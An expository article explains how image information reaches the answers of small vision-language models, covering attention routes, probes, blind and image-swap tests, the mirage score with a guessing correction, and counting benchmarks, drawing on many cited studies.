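# Testing whether visual information reaches the answers of small vision-language models

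## How an image becomes part of a language model's answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Most designs join an image encoder, a network that turns images into vectors, to an ordinary language model. Small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), run on a laptop or a phone, and anyone who downloads the weights can inspect every intermediate value. This makes them convenient for studying whether and how the image affects the answer.

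A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Given a photograph of a dog and asked how many legs it has, a model can produce "four" from the question alone, because its training text made that the likely reply. Researchers use the term "language prior" for the answer a model favours before it receives any image. Sometimes a model's internal vectors hold the right count but its answer is still wrong. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what paths visual information could take through the model. The easiest way to learn them is to follow a single input, in this case a picture of three black dots on a white background with the question "How many dots?"

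### From pixels to image tokens

*SmolVLM* (Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 256 million, 500 million and 2.2 billion parameters. The smallest has an encoder of 93 million parameters and a language model of 135 million. Suppose the dot picture measures 512 by 512 pixels. The encoder cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 patches. It turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine information from different patches. The encoder's final vector for an empty corner may therefore contain information about the dots elsewhere in the picture.

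A sequence of 1,024 vectors is long for a language model this small, so SmolVLM shortens it with pixel shuffle, which stacks each block of $r \times r$ neighbouring vectors into one longer vector, dividing their number by $r^2$. With $r = 4$, 64 vectors remain, each representing a region of 64 by 64 pixels. Marafioti and colleagues found that small models do better at this setting than at the $r = 2$ common in larger ones, although the coarser grid hurts tasks that need exact positions. Counting may suffer too, because if two of the three dots fall in the same region, one vector has to encode that there are two.

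The projector, a layer or small network, then converts each of these vectors to the language model's input width, producing the image tokens. Projectors are usually tiny. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) compared the ten best small models on a public leaderboard and found that the language model held roughly 40 to 90 percent of the parameters and the encoder 10 to 30 percent, leaving very few for the projector in most of them. The 256-million-parameter model has a relatively large encoder, with over a third of its parameters.

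To combine an image with text, the software usually puts a run of placeholder tokens into the prompt, looks up their vectors as if they were words, and overwrites those vectors with the image tokens, as Hugging Face's *Train Your Own Encoder-Free VLM in $100* (2026) explains. The language model then processes the image and text as one sequence. Hugging Face's *nanoVLM* (2025), a teaching toolkit, wraps the user's words in a plain template, so the text here would be "Question: How many dots? Answer:". The image tokens come before this text, and the final colon is the last position, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. Some newer designs have no separate encoder. In the one described in Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, a single matrix multiplication with positional information and normalization turns patches into image tokens, and the language model does the remaining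 processing.

### Hidden states, attention and the causal mask

The language model is a stack of layers called decoder layers. After each layer, every position in the list has a vector of its own, its hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

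The starting value $h_i^0$ is the image token or word vector at that position. Each layer adds two things to it, the output $a_i^{\ell}$ of an attention module and the output $f_i^{\ell}$ of a feed-forward network. Attention is a weighted sum over positions. For a single attention head (real layers run several in parallel and add up their outputs) it is

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W h_j^{\ell-1}, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

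Here $W$ is a learned matrix, $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the head computes from the hidden states at positions $i$ and $j$, and the softmax turns their match scores into weights that add up to one. "Position $i$ reads position $j$" is shorthand for a weight $A_{ij}$ above zero. The last ingredient, $M$, is the causal mask:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

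The mask gives later positions a score of minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero, so no position receives information from a later one. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that image tokens placed before the question therefore cannot use its words. The language model computes exactly the same hidden states at the 64 image positions whether the question is "How many dots?" or "What colour is the background?" It has to pick out what the question needs at the text positions, later in the sequence.

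After the final layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position $N$ by a matrix $E$ with one row per vocabulary word, then applies a softmax to get the probability of each word: $P = \operatorname{softmax}(E h_N^L)$. The formula uses no other position's hidden state, so the probability of "three" can depend on the dots only if information about them reaches the hidden state at the last position, the colon.

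Only attention can carry information from the image's positions to the position where the model produces its answer. The feed-forward network, the normalization steps that the equations leave out, and the final multiplication by $E$ each compute their output at a position from that position's vector alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that even within attention, only the weights $A_{ij}$ mix positions, while the learned matrix acts on each vector separately. If the attention term were deleted from every layer, the hidden state at the colon would depend only on the colon's own word vector. That vector is the same whether the image shows three dots, seven dots or a cat, so the model would give identical answer probabilities for all three images. The same paper makes this point with a model that has no layers, which can do no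 better than guess the next word from the current one.

Zhang and colleagues build their experiments on this property, and *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still assumes it. It holds for standard decoders but fails for some of the newest small models, which replace most of their attention layers with layers that need less computation. According to Qwen, Alibaba's model group, only 6 of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B use ordinary attention. The other 18 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which compress everything earlier in the sequence into a state of fixed size, as *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes. That state moves along the sequence and can carry visual information with it. The same paper found that the state does not serve as a memory for looking up particular items, which suggests that detailed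 recall still goes through attention. A small number such as a dot count might not need such a lookup.

Image information can also reach the answer through convolutions. The 350-million-parameter language model in Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) has 6 attention blocks and 10 short-convolution blocks, and Liquid AI builds its vision-language models on this family. Each convolution mixes a position with the two before it, so one block carries information at most two positions forward, and ten carry it at most twenty. With a question as short as "How many dots?", that is probably enough to link the last few image tokens to the colon without attention. *Sightline* (2026), which traces data through applications built on language models, concludes that the attention layers in hybrid models account only for the flow that passes through attention. Blocking attention from text to image,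 which closes every path in a standard decoder, leaves some open in these hybrids.

### Presence, influence and route

"The model uses the image" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that supports one may provide little evidence about the others.

Visual information is *present* at a position and layer if it can be recovered from the hidden state there. Researchers usually check for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the number of dots, from hidden states. They then test the probe on new pictures.

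The image *influences* the answer if changing the image changes the probabilities of the answers while the question stays fixed. In symbols, for a question $q$ there are two images $v$ and $v'$ and some answer $a$ with

$$P(a \mid v, q) \neq P(a \mid v', q)$$

If swapping one image for another changes the answer to the same question, the answer and the image are statistically dependent given that question, provided that both images can occur in the set under study. The experimenter chooses the image and holds the words constant, so nothing else can produce the dependence. One such pair of images is enough to establish influence, but ruling it out would require testing every pair.

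Influence travels by a particular *route* if specific positions and layers carry it from the image tokens to the last position.

Visual information can be present in a model without influencing its answer. If every text position gave the 64 image positions an attention weight of zero in every layer, the hidden state at the colon would depend on the text alone. A model whose language prior is "two" would then give that answer for any picture. The image tokens for three dots would still differ from those for four, and a probe trained on them could report "three" with perfect accuracy. The same thing happens to a lesser extent in ordinary models. The final-layer hidden states at the image positions are not used by any later layer or by the output formula, so they cannot affect the answer, whatever a probe recovers from them.

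A probe can also perform computation that the model never does. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector for black stones on a 19 by 19 board, applies it to each of the 361 image tokens, and calls the sum of the detections the hidden number. For the dot picture, such a detector would fire on three tokens (if no two dots share one), giving a sum of three. But the researchers' code does the addition. The count is present in the raw pixels in this loose sense too, so saying that it is present means little without knowing where the probe reads and how simple it is. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) likewise warns that its own probes can exploit information that the model does not successfully use when it generates an answer.

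Real models come close to the imaginary one. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, each with an original and a version edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich given a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters answered correctly for 138 of the unedited pictures. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same, now wrong, answer for the edited picture. Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state at the last position. When the model answered with the familiar count, the probe put more than half its probability on the true count at some intermediate layer in 49.8 percent of cases, and in 62.5 percent for the 7-billion version. So in about half or more of these failures, the right number could be recovered from the position that produces the answer.

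The extra leg did influence the model's answer probabilities, but in most pairs not enough to change the answer word. Zhou and colleagues took the last position's final-layer state from the run on the edited picture and put it into the run on the original. This raised the model's score for the true count relative to its score for the familiar one by 0.301 on average. Because a swap at that point carries over the model's entire output for the edited picture, 0.301 is also the average effect of the edit itself. The relative score is a logarithm of odds, so the shift multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by about 1.35.

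An image can influence a model's answer without making it correct. If a model answers "four" to three dots and "six" to five, the image is influencing it, but both answers are wrong. The model might also be responding to something other than the number of dots, such as the total amount of black in the picture, which usually grows with the number of dots. And a model whose language prior is "three" will answer correctly for a picture of three dots even if the image has no influence.

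If a model's answer changes from "three" to "four" whenever a fourth dot appears in the image, two different computations could produce the change. On the *direct route*, attention moves visual information from the image tokens straight to the last position. On the *text-mediated route*, attention first moves the information to question tokens such as "dots", and then from those tokens to the last position. The text-mediated route needs at least two attention layers, because attention in each layer works on the hidden states from the previous layer. Two models that use different routes could assign the same probabilities to every answer for every image, so their answers alone cannot show which route each model uses. A single model can also use both routes, in proportions that vary with the question and perhaps with the model's size.

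Experiments inside models of 7 to 13 billion parameters have pointed mainly to the text-mediated route, though *VisiPruner* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about how and at what depth the text takes up visual information. Finding the count at a question token would not show which route the model used to answer. The word "dots" starts out with the same vector for every picture, so a count that a probe recovers there must have come from the image, but the last position may have received the number from somewhere else.

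## Removing or swapping the image

A researcher can test whether an image influences a model's answer by keeping the question fixed, changing the image and comparing the answers. The test does not require access to the model's internals, so it works on commercial systems as well as small open models. The researcher can remove the image, replace it with a blank or noisy one, use the image from another question, or use an image that changes the correct answer. The evidence gets stronger in that order because each input is closer to what the model normally receives.

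*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to 2017, when Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on an early visual question answering dataset could answer correctly from the question text alone. Goyal's group responded with a balanced dataset that pairs each question with two similar images requiring different answers.

### Leaving the image out

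In the simplest blind test, the model receives "How many dots?" and no picture. The researcher does this for a whole set of questions and computes the image contribution:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

Removing the image leaves the words of the prompt unchanged but also removes 64 image tokens, so the input gets shorter and the question moves to an earlier position in the sequence. A clear fall in accuracy shows that the model's score depended on receiving an image. ("What a few dozen questions can establish" covers how large a fall must be to count as clear.) However, the average can hide changes in individual answers. If the image turns 20 wrong answers into right ones and 15 right answers into wrong ones, it has influenced at least 35 answers, but $\Delta$ reflects only the net gain of 5.

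Singla and colleagues used the test to check their own benchmark. They took 540 images from 21 existing datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each: one based on the original question, one on sub-questions about what the image shows, one on both, and one on the image alone. All eleven models did worse on the new questions than on the original ones. On the questions written from the image alone, Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8 to 10.0 percent and Qwen3.5-9B from 69.3 to 42.0 percent. The new questions could simply be harder, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8 percent of Gemini's own answers to the image-only set. So the researchers also ran six open models, of 4 to 11 billion parameters, without the images. Accuracy dropped to between 1 and 9 percent. Even on the original questions, models that scored 40 to 69 percent with the image scored 5 to 9 percent without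 it. Averaged over the four new versions, the image contribution was 16 to 45 points.

These blind scores are far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on four-option questions, which suggests that the models were answering in free form, declining to answer, or both. A model that says it cannot see an image scores zero, though it may have a strong language prior that would show if it had to choose. Its measured image contribution then equals its full accuracy with the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a medical finding when they withheld the X-ray. They left refusals out of their accuracy figures and reported them separately. For a language model that received only the question text, accuracy was 55.3 percent without the refusals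 and 49.8 percent with refusals marked wrong.

Blind tests also help people write benchmark questions. For the Polish benchmark PoVisLE, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (*Jako Tako or Fluent?*, 2026) rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the picture. They also showed models the picture and the answer options without the question. If models still picked the right option more than about 60 percent of the time, the options were giving the answer away, and the annotators revised them.

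### The mirage score and what guessing does to it

Instead of subtracting the blind accuracy, one can divide by the sighted accuracy. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call the result the mirage score:

$$M = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}}$$

They tested four commercial models then at the frontier (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. In the blind condition, they left out the images or video frames and kept the prompts unchanged, including the instruction to answer from the image. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent and were highest on the medical ones.

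Guessing inflates this ratio. Suppose a model gets 50 percent on four-option questions with the image and 25 percent without. Its mirage score is 0.5, as if half its performance needed no vision, yet 25 percent is what a model that knows nothing would get. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $m$ options on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/m$. Solving for $k$ in both conditions and dividing gives a corrected ratio:

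$$M_c = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{without}} - 1/m}{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - 1/m}$$

In the example this is $0/0.25 = 0$, as it should be.

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, so both ratios can be calculated. The last column is calculated assuming four options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two benchmarks.

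| Benchmark | Model | Without image | With image | Contribution (points) | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 28.1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 18.4 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 36.4 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 21.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 16.7 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
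| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 39.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The blind scores are well above chance, so these models get a good deal from the text, but the correction lowers the range from 0.47–0.75 to 0.25–0.64. The table also conflicts with one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from images for every model and benchmark. That would require $M$ to be above 0.5 in every case, and Gemini-3-Pro falls below 0.5 twice. The counts come from a later step in the paper and may belong to a separate run.

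Chance may also explain part of the high mirage scores on the medical benchmarks. One of the three, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing gets 50 percent. A model that guesses randomly without the image and gets 75 percent with it has a mirage score of 50/75, or 0.67.

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of each benchmark. Guessing affects this procedure too. If three models chose independently at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49 percent of the questions, and the procedure would remove those. Rotating the answer options helps somewhat. Kołos and colleagues gave credit only when a model chose the right answer in every rotation, which a model guessing at random each time would do on about 0.4 percent of four-option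 questions. A model that always picks the most plausible-sounding option would still pass whenever that option is right.

*Mirage* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with no image encoder, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the benchmark, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's wording gives away enough to produce a winning score. It is weaker evidence about the other models, which had not had that training and may have been using the X-rays.

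The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues reran GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without images, adding an instruction that said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the added instruction in 23 of 30 categories and worse in 5. The researchers suggest that a model answering as if an image were present uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. The added instruction also asked for a written reason, so the two prompts differed in more than the mention of the missing image. Either way, benchmark designers who screen questions by asking a model to guess may miss some that it can answer from the text.

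Models often don't mention that an image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about nonexistent images, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60 percent of the time on average. Other researchers have trained probes to detect this behaviour, and that work belongs in "Reading counts from hidden states".

### Why training permits a model to ignore the image

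Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that the usual training objective does little to prevent such answers. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. The best possible model that uses the image reaches a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question and the image are known. The best model that ignores the image reaches $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information between answer and image:

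$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

How much ignoring the image raises the lowest achievable loss depends on the training questions. Suppose pictures of dogs are paired with the question "How many legs?", the answer is "four" 95 percent of the time and "three" otherwise, and the picture always settles it. The increase is then 0.29 bits per question. With pictures that show one to eight dots equally often and a question about the number of dots, it is 3 bits. Training mostly on questions like the first therefore gives a model little incentive to use the image. Still, whenever the image adds information about the answer, a model that uses it can reach a lower loss than one that doesn't. The equation shows that ignoring the image may raise the loss only slightly, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model ignores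 it.

The second part of the argument applies to blind tests. Ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the model would answer them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that a model answers such a question as it would if shown the most likely image given the question. Asked "How many dots?" with no picture, it would answer as if shown a typical picture of dots.

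To test whether models could learn to decline questions without a valid image, the researchers trained ten base models, in 15 configurations, on four versions of each question: with its own image, a black image, a different image from the same domain, and an image from another domain. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Before training, the models answered between 45.0 and 88.2 percent of the invalid inputs as though the image were valid. After training, they answered 2.9 to 18.1 percent, and most of these remaining errors involved images from the same domain. Some models also began to decline valid questions, at rates from 3.5 to 25.0 percent across four training runs of one model. The results support the claim that missing supervision is the problem, but they do not show whether models imagine a likely picture, which the experiment did not test.

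The experiment also shows a weakness of image contribution as a measure. A model that has learned to decline to answer will score close to zero in a blind test, so its measured image contribution rises even if it uses images no better than before. On MMStar, an outside benchmark, the trained models' accuracy with images stayed within one point of the original model's.

### Blank and noisy images

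Replacing the real image with a blank one keeps the number and position of image tokens the same, so a shorter input cannot explain a drop in accuracy. But a blank image still has content. If the question is "How many dots?", the correct answer for a white square is "zero". A model that gives this answer is reading the image well, but is scored as wrong because its answer doesn't match the original answer key.

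Something similar happened in the chest X-ray audit, where Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same noise image and, in another run, with the same photograph of a cat. Three multimodal models that responded to real X-rays (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B) said No whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present. They therefore kept exactly the correct answers that had been No with the real X-rays, which were 25 to 41 percent of their correct answers. These percentages depend on the mix of Yes and No in the test set and indicate almost nothing about how much the models could answer from the text alone. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, and in 1,562 of the cases with the cat photograph it replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

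The audit included simple classifiers, one for each finding, that used image features and had no language model. Given noise, they output Yes 76.6 percent of the time and kept 65.1 percent of their correct answers. They could not have used the wording of the question, so these outputs came from the features the classifiers received for an unfamiliar input. A multimodal model that keeps two thirds of its accuracy on noise may also be responding to such features rather than to the wording.

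### Another question's image

Replacing the image with one from another question keeps the input normal. If the model is asked to count dots, a picture of five dots is as ordinary as a picture of three, and the model has no obvious reason to refuse. A changed answer shows that the image influences the answer, but after a random swap we don't know whether the answer should have changed. The new picture may show three dots too, and for yes-or-no questions the correct answer will often be the same for both pictures.

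Lotfinia and colleagues dealt with this by making two kinds of swap. One replaces the X-ray with another patient's that has the same label for the finding in question, so the correct answer stays the same. The other uses a patient with the opposite label, so the correct answer changes. Let $S$ be the percentage of originally correct answers that survive the same-label swap, and $F$ the percentage that change under the opposite-label swap. The researchers subtract the changes that happen anyway:

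$$\text{premium} = F - (100 - S)$$

A model that always answers Yes has $S = 100$ and $F = 0$, so its premium is zero. A model that answers at random has 50 for both and also gets zero. Only a model whose answers track the label scores above zero, and a perfect one reaches 100.

They applied this to eight systems with publicly available weights, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions from hospital X-ray data and computing the swap rates on the 1,852 that ask whether a finding is present. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model, gave only Yes answers, so its premium was zero. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0 percent of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6 percent when it did not, a difference within the margin of error. The three multimodal models that responded to the label had premiums of 22.7 to 30.9, and the image-only classifiers reached 41.8. MedGemma-1.5-4B, the smallest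 of the multimodal models, changed 23.9 percent of its correct answers under the same-label swap and 53.5 percent under the opposite-label swap, for a premium of 29.6. All systems fell into the same groups on a second dataset.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading for these groups. In one block of 452 questions, every finding was present, so always answering Yes scored 100 percent. A medical language model that never received an X-ray scored 91.8 percent on that block, higher than Gemma-4-26B. The researchers therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on Yes cases and on No cases. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent on this measure. On the questions that need the image, the text-only model had a balanced accuracy of 53.0 percent, and Gemma-4-26B, the best multimodal model, had 63.4 percent.

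The multimodal models that passed the test still kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label. Image-only classifiers, which have no question text to rely on, kept 40.5 percent, so many of the multimodal models' unchanged answers probably come from misreading the second X-ray rather than ignoring it. A swap test alone cannot distinguish between these two causes.

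Another patient's X-ray also differs in many ways unrelated to the finding, so the researchers tested the evidence itself by blacking out the region a radiologist had marked. This changed 33.5 percent of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, while a mask of the same size in a far corner changed 5.6 percent. A mask at a matching anatomical position, mostly the mirror image of the marked region, changed 15.3 percent, so part of the effect comes from covering any piece of lung. An answer that stays the same under the mask doesn't necessarily come from the language prior. Masking the marked region changed only 6.3 percent of the image-only classifiers' correct answers, presumably because signs of a disease often extend beyond the marked box.

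### Images that differ only in the answer

A counterfactual pair consists of two pictures with the same question but different correct answers. Ideally the pictures differ only in the detail that changes the answer. For example, the second picture might add a fourth dot to a white square without moving the other three. A model that answers from its language prior alone gives the same answer to both pictures, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

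Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *See, Think, Use* how far this test can disagree with a blank-image test. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B counting questions about pictures edited to contradict common knowledge, such as a pig with the wrong number of legs. Replacing the edited picture with a grey one changed 94.6 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and 68.7 percent of InternVL3.5-8B's, so by the blank-image test both models depend heavily on the image.

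The researchers then compared each edited picture with its original. In a separate request, they asked the model to draw a box around every leg (or whatever the question was about). They kept the pairs in which the number of boxes differed, which suggests that the model had registered the edit, and measured how often the answer differed too. With $C$ for the model's answer and $A$ for its boxes on images $v$ and $v'$:

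$$\text{USE} = \Pr\left[\,C(v,q) \neq C(v',q) \;\middle|\; A(v,q) \not\sim A(v',q)\,\right]$$

The sign $\not\sim$ means that the boxes differ in the relevant way, here in number. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer in only 10.9 percent of these pairs, and InternVL3.5-8B in only 24.6 percent.

Both results are right, because the models needed the image to give the familiar answer. Without any image, they gave the familiar number of legs for 16.6 and 6.6 percent of the edited items, but with the edited picture they did so for 75.9 and 63.6 percent. The model recognizes a pig in the picture and then gives the usual number of legs for a pig. Removing the picture removes the animal's identity as well as the evidence of its leg count, so the answer changes and the model seems to have been reading the count from the image. A blind test can therefore show that an image contributes a lot to the answers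 even when it doesn't supply the detail that the question asks for.

The same models do much better on ordinary images. When they were asked whether an object was in a photograph from which it had been erased, the answer changed in 91.5 and 76.0 percent of the pairs in which the boxes had changed. The failure on the edited animals therefore seems related to conflict with a strong prior.

The measure is somewhat imprecise because it counts any change of answer, including a change from one wrong number to another, and treats boxes drawn in a separate request as what the model perceived while answering. When Ding and colleagues put the boxes into the prompt before the question, USE on the edited pictures rose above 60 percent for both models. With a larger budget of image tokens, the same change raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 8.1 to 29.8 percent but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's from 10.5 to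 7.2 percent, because InternVL's boxes were usually wrong.

### Failing to perceive and failing to use

A wrong answer to a counterfactual image has at least two possible causes. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) defines them in terms of $e(I)$, the evidence a model extracts from an image $I$. In a perceptual failure, $e(I)$ lacks what the answer depends on. In a process failure, $e(I)$ contains it, but the final answer is not the one the evidence implies. Nobody can observe $e(I)$ directly, so each study needs a stand-in for it. Ding and colleagues used boxes, while *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) uses the image encoder. It reports that in all six models tested, the encoder registers a disturbance of the evidence even though the answers to many questions stay the same.

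In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters that scored close to zero on questions about animals with the wrong number of legs. For each model, they trained a separate network to redraw the input picture from the hidden states at the image positions after the last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it had no examples of extra legs to learn from. When people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures, they found the edited number in 93.4 to 97.8 percent of cases.

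Final-layer states at the image positions cannot affect the answer, but their contents came from the image positions in earlier layers, which the text positions can read. The leg count was therefore available to the rest of the model in some form. That form may not have been easy to use, because the researchers needed a trained drawing network and human viewers to recover the count.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested six models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on 3,049 counterfactual images. They told the models to consider only the image and checked whether the models gave a higher probability to the answer that fitted the image than to the one that fitted common knowledge. The models did so 45.7 percent of the time, slightly below chance (50 percent). When a sentence stating the same fact replaced the image, the rate was 73.9 percent. When told to ignore the evidence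 and answer from general knowledge, the models did about equally well with images (68.9 percent) and sentences (69.5 percent).

The researchers read the gap of 28 points as a failure to use visual evidence. Part of it could still be perception, because a model given the sentence "this horse has five legs" doesn't have to count the legs, and the researchers treat the text condition as an upper bound. The gap also grew with model size in all three families, because larger models improved faster at following a stated fact than at following a picture. Measured by how often a model obeyed both instructions on the same item, the gap rose from 9.1 points in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 20.6 in the 7-billion version.

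## Counting questions as a test of vision

Many of the experiments described so far ask a model how many things a picture shows. Counting suits this kind of test because a program can check the one-word answer, and because adding or erasing one object changes the correct answer while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The question also doesn't have to include a possible answer. A model that guesses will be right half the time on a yes-or-no question such as "Are there three dots?", but only 11 percent of the time on "How many dots?" if the pictures show one to nine dots equally often.

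Counts below ten also make it easier to study the model's internals. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, stopped at nine because language models split longer numbers differently. For example, "42" may be one token for one model and two for another. A one-digit answer usually takes a single token, so the probabilities at the last position cover the whole answer.

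Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, make a stronger claim for counting, that it "cannot be bypassed through semantic memorization or dataset priors". For one kind of question set, this follows from arithmetic. Suppose every picture comes with the same question and each of $n$ counts appears equally often. A model that ignores the image gives each answer $c$ with a fixed probability $p_c$, so its expected accuracy is

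$$\sum_{c=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, p_c \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}$$

If all $n$ possible counts are equally common and the question doesn't hint at the count, no language prior can beat $1/n$ accuracy, so accuracy clearly above that level has to come from the image. This doesn't show that the model counted, since it may have responded to something correlated with the number.

### Numbers that don't come from counting

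Models tend to give some numbers as answers more often than others. Le, Irawan and Vo (2026), in *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, tested ten models of 3 to 11 billion parameters on CountingTricks, a set of generated pictures of circles, squares and triangles, with 1,000 pictures for each of 32 layouts. LLaVA-1.5-7B was never right when there were seven, eight, nine or eleven objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right for 99.3 percent of the pictures with two objects, none with eleven, and 20.1 percent with twelve. Twelve objects should be at least as hard to count as eleven, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why Qwen was never right about eleven. Le and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on numbers that are frequent in their training text, though they did not measure those frequencies. Their standard prompt used "7" to illustrate the answer format, but LLaVA can't have been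 copying it, because it would then have been right about the pictures with seven objects.

An experimenter can accidentally bias a model towards one number. Alghisi and colleagues listed all the possible answers after each question, in shuffled order, and the models that generate text did better on nine objects than on six, seven or eight. When the researchers left out the list, performance fell steadily as the number of objects rose. The models may have been choosing the largest number listed for any picture with many objects.

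A model's tendency to favour one number distorts a counting test most when the answers are unevenly distributed. PixMo-Count, a collection of 38,000 photographs with automatic labels, has an average of 3.66 objects per picture. Three is a more common answer than eight in its training images, and about two thirds of the questions are about people. A model that learned to answer "three" when asked about people would do well on such data without using the picture.

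The wording of the question can also change the score on the same pictures. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (November 2025) tried five prompts of increasing detail. The plainest was "Count the number of distinct objects in this image". The others named the objects' colour, their pattern, both, or both plus their shape. When the background had a pattern, naming the colour raised accuracy from 9.0 to 16.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 16.9 to 26.4 percent for Kimi-VL-A3B, which activates about 3 billion parameters at a time. The plain prompt leaves it unclear whether stripes or spots in the background are "distinct objects", so some of the wrong answers to it may reflect a different reading of the question.

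When the objects themselves had a pattern, describing them in more detail lowered accuracy. Naming the pattern reduced InternVL3-9B's accuracy from 25.4 to 11.8 percent, and the fullest description reduced Qwen2.5-VL-32B's from 24.0 to 13.2 percent. Sengupta and colleagues compare this to cognitive load in people. The models may also have failed to match a name such as "checkerboard" to the pattern in the picture, in which case the drop would reflect a problem with vocabulary rather than counting.

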